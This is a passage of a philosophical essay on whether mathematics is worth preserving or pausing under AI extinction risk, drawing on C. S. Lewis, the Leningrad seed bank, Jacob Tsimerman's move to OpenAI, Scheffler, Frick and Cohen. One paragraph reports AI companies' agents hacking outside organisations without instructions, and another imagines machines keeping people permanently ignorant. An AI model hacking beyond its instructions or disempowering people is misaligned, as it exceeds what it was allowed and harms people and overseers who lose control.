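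Lewis told the students that the war had not created a new situation. "Human life has always been lived on the edge of a precipice," he said, and if people had put off the search for knowledge and beauty until they were safe, they would never have begun. He said people have proposed theorems in besieged cities and made jokes on the scaffold because it is human nature. He thought students who tried to give up intellectual life for the war would end up with a worse one, reading bad books instead of good ones.

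Lewis agreed that some things matter more than learning. We may have a duty to save a drowning man even if we die in the attempt. But a person who demanded that all other activity stop until everyone had learned to swim would be a monomaniac. Lewis and Singer, who wrote about a drowning child, both support attempting the rescue, but they draw different conclusions from their examples.

Lewis's argument against waiting for safety only partly carries over from war to extinction. It is a good reply to anyone who wants to put off mathematics until there is no danger, since that day won't come, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the next ten years are unusually dangerous and wants to spend them on something else. Many of Lewis's listeners soon did that when they went into the army, and he wasn't telling them to refuse.

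He also tried to calm his listeners by pointing out that war doesn't make death more common, because everybody dies anyway. This is no comfort when the threat is extinction, because nobody would be left to carry on the work. When a student died in 1940, other people inherited the libraries, and we know about the theorems from besieged cities because somebody outlived the sieges.

The most religious part of Lewis's argument carries over best. As a Christian, Lewis believed his students were always on their way to heaven or hell, which mattered infinitely more than any war, and he still thought they should study. If people should study even when the stakes are infinite, then high stakes alone can't be a reason to stop. But Lewis thought people could study to the glory of God, so learning Greek might serve the higher purpose too. Topology probably does nothing to prevent extinction, so a topologist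 who worries about AI does have to choose between doing mathematics and trying to prevent extinction.

### The seeds in Leningrad

Scholars in Leningrad died protecting their work. Before the Second World War, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov and his colleagues had gathered one of the world's largest collections of crop seeds at their institute there, perhaps 250,000 samples, so that breeders could develop hardier and more productive plants. German forces besieged the city from September 1941 to January 1944, and hundreds of thousands of people starved. The institute's staff guarded the seeds, nuts and potatoes from rats, frost and hungry people, and didn't eat them. Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the rice, died of hunger surrounded by thousands of packets of it.

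Published figures for how many of the staff died range from nine to about thirty, and it isn't always clear whom they include. Vavilov wasn't there, because the Soviet secret police had arrested him in 1940. He also died of hunger, in prison in 1943.

The staff could hardly have saved Leningrad with the seeds, though keeping food locked up in a starving city may seem monstrous. If the samples weighed 40 grams each on average, the collection came to ten tonnes, or 4 grams for each of the roughly 2.5 million people in the city when the siege began. The same ten tonnes would have given 50 members of staff half a kilogram a day for more than a year, so they could probably have saved themselves by eating it.

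The staff believed that the collection would help to feed people after the war, and breeders did go on using it. So they were putting other people's survival above their own, rather than scholarship above survival. A topologist can't cite their example to justify the same sacrifice unless lives depend on her work. But the staff also seem to have been loyal to the work itself. Vadim Lekhnovich, who guarded the potatoes and survived, later said that it hadn't been hard to keep from eating the collection, because it was the cause of his life and of his comrades' lives.

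### From the Fields Medal to OpenAI

At a press conference for the winners of this year's Fields Medals on 23 July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. The next day he told Understanding AI that he was trying to use the publicity to direct as many people as he could into the field.

BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks a machine learning lab is the best place to work on it. According to Quanta Magazine, he wants mathematicians to study how systems of many AI agents behave and to prove that these systems won't act in unintended ways. Someone would first have to define "unintended" precisely, and a proof would be only as reassuring as that definition.

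Tsimerman expects AI to surpass mathematicians soon, so by his own reckoning he is giving up less than Grothendieck did. He had also just won the greatest prize in his subject, and the mathematician Peter Woit, quoted by BetaKit, points out that he has no larger award left to win. He had quit at the top before, when he retired from contests after a perfect score. But his paper with Critch on omnicide came out in 2025, before he knew about the medal, so his worry about extinction isn't just an excuse for leaving. The notes to a podcast interview recorded ten days after he won (TOE, 2026) describe him as grieving and his departure from academia as temporary.

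He wrote that he was happy to see *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from AI companies' employees that supports the ability to slow down. That is a weaker position than calling for a pause now, and a person can hold it while working for a company that is going as fast as it can.

Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, suggested that Tsimerman is wasting his talent, comparing the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". But if Tsimerman's forecast is right, people won't be doing mathematics at the top level for much longer.

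A more serious objection is that Tsimerman is joining a company that builds the technology he fears. In the weeks before he announced his move, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organisations without instructions to do so. Grothendieck's complaint about military money applies almost unchanged. Even if OpenAI lets Tsimerman say whatever he likes, having a Fields medallist on the safety team makes the company look more responsible, which may benefit it more than his research does. Safety work can also make a model easier to sell, and so help fund the next one.

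In his favour, someone inside the company can study models that outsiders never see and may be able to influence how it trains them. What he learns there may also be useful after he leaves. Rotblat was the only signatory of the 1955 manifesto who had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Russell asked him to chair the press conference because he could answer technical questions about the hydrogen bomb.

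Rotblat also knew why he had joined, so he could tell when the reason no longer held. For Tsimerman, the equivalent might be finding that the company ignored its safety team. People can easily stay past such a point. Rotblat thought many of his colleagues carried on after Germany's defeat largely out of inertia, because they had come so far that they wanted to see the bomb finished.

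## What is worth preserving if survival comes first

Grothendieck, Rotblat and Tsimerman all wanted humanity to survive, but people who share that aim can disagree about what has to survive. It could be living human bodies, a way of life, the ability to care about things, or the knowledge people have built up. We can't use the priority of survival to rank everything else until we know which of these it covers.

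In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns tests the possible answers with cases where some people survive but something else is lost. In one, only one man and one woman remain, barely able to stay alive. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, which ends art, science and complex language. In a third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. None of these is extinction in the biological sense, but Finneron-Burns suspects that people who worry about extinction would find them about as troubling. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

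If she is right, culture is part of what has to survive, even though it also competes with survival for money. That alone doesn't justify preserving mathematics, since people could have a rich culture without it.

### Doomsday and infertility

The worth of culture may also depend on survival. In his lectures, Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how much of what we do now would still seem worth doing if nobody came after us. (By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die. The lectures became the book *Death and the Afterlife* in 2013, with replies from other philosophers.)

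Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler doubts that many people would be indifferent to this just because they won't be there to see it. He expects them to lose interest above all in projects whose success may be far off, or whose value lies in helping many people over a long time. Cancer research fits both descriptions. Researchers happily work on cures that they don't expect to live to see, but in his view they would be discouraged if everyone else were going to die soon after them.

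The asteroid also kills your family and friends, which might explain the dismay. So Scheffler also considers a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early in this case, but he still expects apathy and despair. He thinks that even reading a novel or trying to understand quantum mechanics might stop being rewarding. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

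He allows some exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain and still value their friends. They might also keep playing games, since putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game. But he suspects that games are partly a break from things that do matter, and people might not enjoy the break if nothing else mattered.

Scheffler is unsure whether the value of intellectual work depends on humanity's survival. He imagines a historian who hears that humanity is ending and loses interest in his research on Bulgarian military history. The historian may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that the value of his research depended on its place in a continuing human history.

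### A long project

In January 1967 Robert Langlands sent André Weil a 17-page handwritten letter with conjectures linking number theory to harmonic analysis, the study of how functions break down into simple waves. More than fifty years later, mathematicians were still proving some of the conjectures that grew out of it.

Suppose a 30-year-old joins this work, knows about the asteroid and expects to live another fifty years. The programme may not be finished before the asteroid hits. If it is, most of the readers she might have had will never be born, and her students won't have time to train many students of their own. The work has both features that worry Scheffler. It also belongs to a tradition, and he describes traditions as a way to preserve what people value beyond a single lifetime.

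Superhuman AI might remove one of these problems by finishing the programme while she was alive to read the result. She would not make the discovery herself, but she could spend the fifty years working out why the conjectures are true. A mathematician who wants to understand something therefore has less to fear from doomsday than one who wants to leave something behind.

Scheffler's asteroid is certain to hit, unlike the threats people face. Suppose a paper would have ten readers a year for 200 years, or 2,000 in all. If there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out this year and none after that, the expected number of readers is 1,800. With a 1% chance every year, it is only about 860. A long project can easily be worth starting in a dangerous year, but the case for it is much weaker if the danger persists.

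### What keeps its value at the end

Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler that doomsday would not diminish whatever we value for its own sake. He wrote that an artist could find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting or string quartet, even if nobody would be around to admire it after those thirty days. Producing a proof could be satisfying in the same way.

Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that people can value a kind of work without being motivated to produce more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink before anyone finds it, and doubts that Frankfurt would write his reply to Scheffler there. He argues that hard creative work usually needs an audience, which was also Borretti's worry about programming. But Altshuler recognizes that the island example only shows a need for company in the present, which the last mathematicians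 would have for decades. He thinks they would also miss future readers, partly because people tell good work from a fad by whether approval lasts.

Susan Wolf thinks people would be disoriented at first but would have no good reason not to "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other", she says in a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*. Wolf is describing how people ought to react, while Scheffler is mostly predicting how they would, so both could be right.

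Quite a lot of mathematics fits Wolf's list. The domino puzzle takes an hour, and the pleasure of seeing why the cut board can't be covered doesn't depend on anyone being alive next century. Explaining it to a friend helps the friend. People who grew up knowing they were the last generation might choose projects they could finish, as people do now because they know they will die. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, and expects them to lack confidence in their activities from the start. Lerner (2015), in his review *Death and the Afterlife*, complains that Scheffler cites no psychological research for such predictions, and Scheffler's critics don't seem to have any either.

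Wolf also uses the example of Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler agrees that this is funny because the end is billions of years away, but he thinks Alvy might have a point if the end came soon after Alvy's own death. Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework either way. In a remark that Lerner quotes, Scheffler admits he can't fully explain why the date should make so much difference.

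Reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, in which investors are paid only from later investors' money. If each generation's work got all its worth from the next generation's, the last generation's work would be worthless, and so, in turn, would the work of every earlier generation, including ours.

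The worth of our work can therefore depend only partly on the work of later generations. Suppose each generation's work is worth 1 in itself, plus half of whatever the next generation's work is worth. The last generation's work is then worth 1, the previous generation's 1.5, and the one before that 1.75. With five generations still to come, the figure is about 1.97, and it never goes above 2 however many follow. The numbers are invented, but they show how the next few generations could matter a great deal to the worth of our work while the end of the universe hardly matters at all. In this example, the last mathematicians' work is worth about half of what it would have been if many generations had followed.

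Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, suggests that we care about humanity's future because we are attached to humanity, not because we contribute to it. That would explain why a mathematician whose papers nobody reads might be just as upset about the asteroid as a famous one.

### The things we value, or valuing

Scheffler thinks that to value something is normally to want it to last. Seana Shiffrin asks whether doomsday dismays us because we would lose the particular things we value, or because nobody would be left to value anything. According to the blog post *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), she leans towards the second explanation, and by valuing she means the human practice of caring about things and acting for reasons.

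She argues that valuable things sometimes ought to end, and that values change. This can be painful, but doomsday is so dispiriting because everything would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons". Galois's theory led mathematicians to forget Abel's original proof, which was a loss for a good reason. If a university closed its mathematics department because a consultant had told the president that mathematics was solved, that would be a loss for a bad reason, and if an asteroid destroyed everything, the loss would have no reason.

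Shiffrin is less troubled by a future in which humans die out but another rational species follows and appreciates what we valued and why. She also imagines discovering that aliens created us very recently and planted false evidence of a long past. She thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as discovering that we had no future.

### Keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. This has little to do with conservative politics, and Cohen was a socialist. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it, and also because of their own connection with it. If a museum offered to burn your grandmother's watercolours and hang slightly better ones, you could refuse on both grounds. Cohen adds that we should accept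 some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to our wishes.

This argument is useful for mathematicians because it can apply even if the machines' mathematics is better, provided that human mathematics is valuable in itself. Nobody could have used it to save the army's human computers, whose employers only wanted the numbers. A large enough gain can also outweigh the bias and justify a replacement. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, tries to explain the bias by what happens to the object. An existing thing loses something if we destroy it, while a replacement we never make loses nothing.

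Johann Frick applies a similar thought to the whole species. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly. But others will survive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters so much. One answer, from Bostrom's arithmetic, is that extinction prevents an enormous number of happy lives. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts this with the view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so the right response is to sustain it.

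The two answers lead to different conclusions if many trillions of people could live either all at once or over a very long time. If only the number of happy lives counts, these futures are equally good. But someone who cherishes humanity has reason to prefer the long one, and doesn't have to want as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Someone who wants to keep a forest has to replace the trees that die, but doesn't have to plant a second forest.

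Frick values humanity for its rational thought, moral sensitivity, music, scientific knowledge and sense of history, among other things. He wants it to survive in a flourishing state rather than grimly endure. He also imagines a future in which the species survives but each generation starts from scratch, not knowing that any earlier one existed. He thinks we would then have lost much of what we mean by humanity.

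### A library, a community and a species

Suppose a foundation has to decide how much to spend on protecting a library of every known proof, a community of mathematicians who understand a good part of it, and the human species. Of these, only the library could outlast humanity.

On Scheffler's view, the species should come first, because the worth of much else depends on people existing in the future. The community comes next, as a tradition that passes on what its members care about. A library that nobody will ever open hardly matters. But he doesn't think just any human future would do. Lerner quotes him conceding that it might be different if our successors were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved".

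Shiffrin's argument makes beings who value things and act for reasons, human or not, the most important thing to preserve. It also makes the library more important, because strangers could learn from it what we valued and why. For that purpose, the library would need more than the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would convince the strangers that the hypothesis is true. They would learn much more from Riemann's own paper about why anyone had wanted to know.

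Cohen's argument gives all three a claim to protection because they exist and have value. He doesn't rank them, but his argument rules out letting the present community die out just because the foundation could start a slightly better one later, or because machines could do better mathematics.

Frick would say that the foundation should protect humanity first, but that the mathematical community is part of what it would be protecting, because scientific knowledge is among the things that make humanity worth sustaining. Musicians and historians could make the same claim about their work, so we can't use his argument to decide how much of the money should go to mathematicians.

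### Machines carry on without people

Suppose that humans die out and machines go on proving theorems. John Baez said this summer that if AI becomes better than people at understanding the deep patterns in reality, mathematics won't have died but "will have moved on". He was talking about machines surpassing living people, but if mathematics is about patterns that exist whether or not anyone looks at them, it's hard to see why it should end with us.

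A good argument for this view comes from history. Greek mathematics outlived the world that produced it because people in Baghdad and later in Toledo translated Euclid, understood him and went further. They didn't share his language or religion. If machines understood Euclid and went further, it would seem arbitrary to say that mathematics had ended because they weren't human.

But Baez assumes that the machines would understand something. In *Science and Method*, which Gamburd quotes, Henri Poincaré imagined a machine that takes in assumptions and puts out theorems, like the legendary Chicago machine that takes in live pigs and puts out hams and sausages. Neither machine needs to know what it is doing. If only machines like that remained, there would be new proofs but nobody to understand them. Thurston's view is that mathematicians produce human understanding, so even a machine with understanding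 of its own would be doing something else. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh wrote in 2022 about an imagined superhuman machine, and he also cared only about its effect on people. He compared mathematics beyond human comprehension to a tree falling in an unpopulated forest.

If humans died out and machines kept proving theorems, the theorems we have would still be true and new proofs would still appear. If the machines understood and cared about what they proved, an inquiry that people began would also continue. The human practice, with its internal goods, would be over. Which of these should be called "mathematics" is partly a matter of choice, but that choice doesn't change what would be lost.

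Whether the continuation would make extinction any less bad depends on why extinction is bad. Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) distinguishes equivalence views, on which extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, from further-loss views, on which the disappearance of humanity is an additional loss. The machines' theorems could make up for some of the loss on a further-loss view, but they are irrelevant on an equivalence view, where what is bad is that people suffer and die. Scheffler thinks nonhuman persons might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that we would find them just as good.

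Finneron-Burns discusses a much more radical conclusion, Derek Shiller's argument that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them. She replies that it may matter to us that humans are the ones who do these things, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe. Cohen's bias towards existing things gives another reason to refuse, but it isn't absolute, so sufficiently good artificial lives might outweigh it. Most people will find a simpler objection decisive, that it is wrong to kill eight billion people to make room for someone better.

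### People who understand nothing

Suppose that people survive in comfort but understand nothing about the machines, medicines and laws that govern their world. Their situation differs somewhat from Finneron-Burns's virus case, because they can still think. They fall in love, argue about justice and play the piano, but they have lost epistemic self-governance and much of the scientific knowledge that Frick values.

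Most people today don't understand how a phone or a central bank works either, but some people do, and a curious 15-year-old can set out to learn. How bad the imagined world is depends largely on whether people there could still do that. They could start learning again if they had the books and nobody stopped them from reading, but they would be disempowered if machines kept them ignorant forever.

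Even then, people who are alive still have a chance that extinction would take away. Ranking this world below one where people are dead and machines have produced magnificent mathematics would mean valuing the theorems more than the people who could read them, and I see little reason to do that.

If everyone dies, the library helps only whatever comes after us. If people survive but the mathematicians don't, the library could save the survivors' descendants centuries of work. They would still have to relearn how to read it, which takes decades in Gowers's story of the pandemic, so it makes sense to protect some teachers too.

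### Three ways to treat a discipline

Someone who puts survival first could keep mathematics because it helps people survive. A government that took this view would pay for mathematicians who study how AI systems fail, model epidemics or design codes to protect power stations. It would also keep experts in other fields as the intellectual reserve that Etingof and Gerovitch describe. It wouldn't fund topology for its own sake. If machines became better than people at all of this work, the government would need people mainly to oversee the machines and would have no reason to fund the rest of the discipline.

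Mathematics is also worth keeping because it is part of a life worth surviving for. Koberda and Kontorovich assume something like this in their Value Axiom. On this view, the money would go to teachers, seminars, libraries and evening classes, and to researchers mainly because they understand things that others want to learn. Being the first to prove something would matter little. But music and history also make lives richer, so mathematics would have to share the budget with them. Cohen's argument would count against dropping any of them entirely, even if the others could fill the gap.

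The harshest policy is to stop mathematics until the emergency is over. The government would pay only to store the proofs and perhaps some recorded lectures, and would move the mathematicians to other work. This makes sense in a short crisis that needs every available worker. It makes less sense when, as with AI, there would be no useful work for most mathematicians to move to. The money saved would also have to achieve more elsewhere to justify the policy. The earlier estimate was that a country needs 1,800 experts to follow new mathematics. At $150,000 each, they would cost $270 million a year, or about 3 cents for every person alive. A government that wanted more money for survival could cut many other things first.

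### An emergency without an end date

The case for stopping depends heavily on how long the emergency lasts. If mathematicians work for 35 years, their ages are evenly spread, and nobody trains new ones, a seventh of them will have retired after five years and all of them after 35. The table compares the share who have retired with the chance that the emergency is still going on, if it has a 10% or a 2% chance of ending each year.

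| Years without training | Mathematicians still working | Chance of still being in the emergency (10% a year) | Chance of still being in the emergency (2% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 43% | 12% | 67% |
| 35 | 0% | 3% | 49% |

If the emergency will probably end within a decade or so, mathematicians who stop work can probably resume it afterwards. If it has only a 2% chance of ending each year, there is about an even chance that the last mathematician will retire before it ends. The pause would then be permanent, unless someone could relearn the subject from books.

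A partial break in mathematical training can be repaired. The First World War killed a large share of the young scientists at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, so the students who arrived in the 1920s had few teachers between their own age and retirement age. Several of them, including André Weil, went to Germany to learn what they had missed. They could do this because mathematicians elsewhere had kept working. If training stopped in every country at once, students would have nowhere to go to learn what they had missed.

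Superhuman AI might do the teaching instead, which would make a break much less serious. But relying on this would be strange if the emergency is that people cannot trust AI.

An open-ended emergency also affects the other two policies. A reserve of experts kept for survival work has to keep replacing its members, so it needs students, and students need some freedom to work on what interests them. The argument from a life worth living becomes stronger, because people can put off many things for five years but not for fifty. If mathematics stops until the danger is over, someone who is 20 now may be 70 before she can begin.

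A government that still wanted to stop training could set an end date in advance. Training would resume after five years unless the government could show that the danger was as great as before and that the mathematicians it had moved were doing some good.
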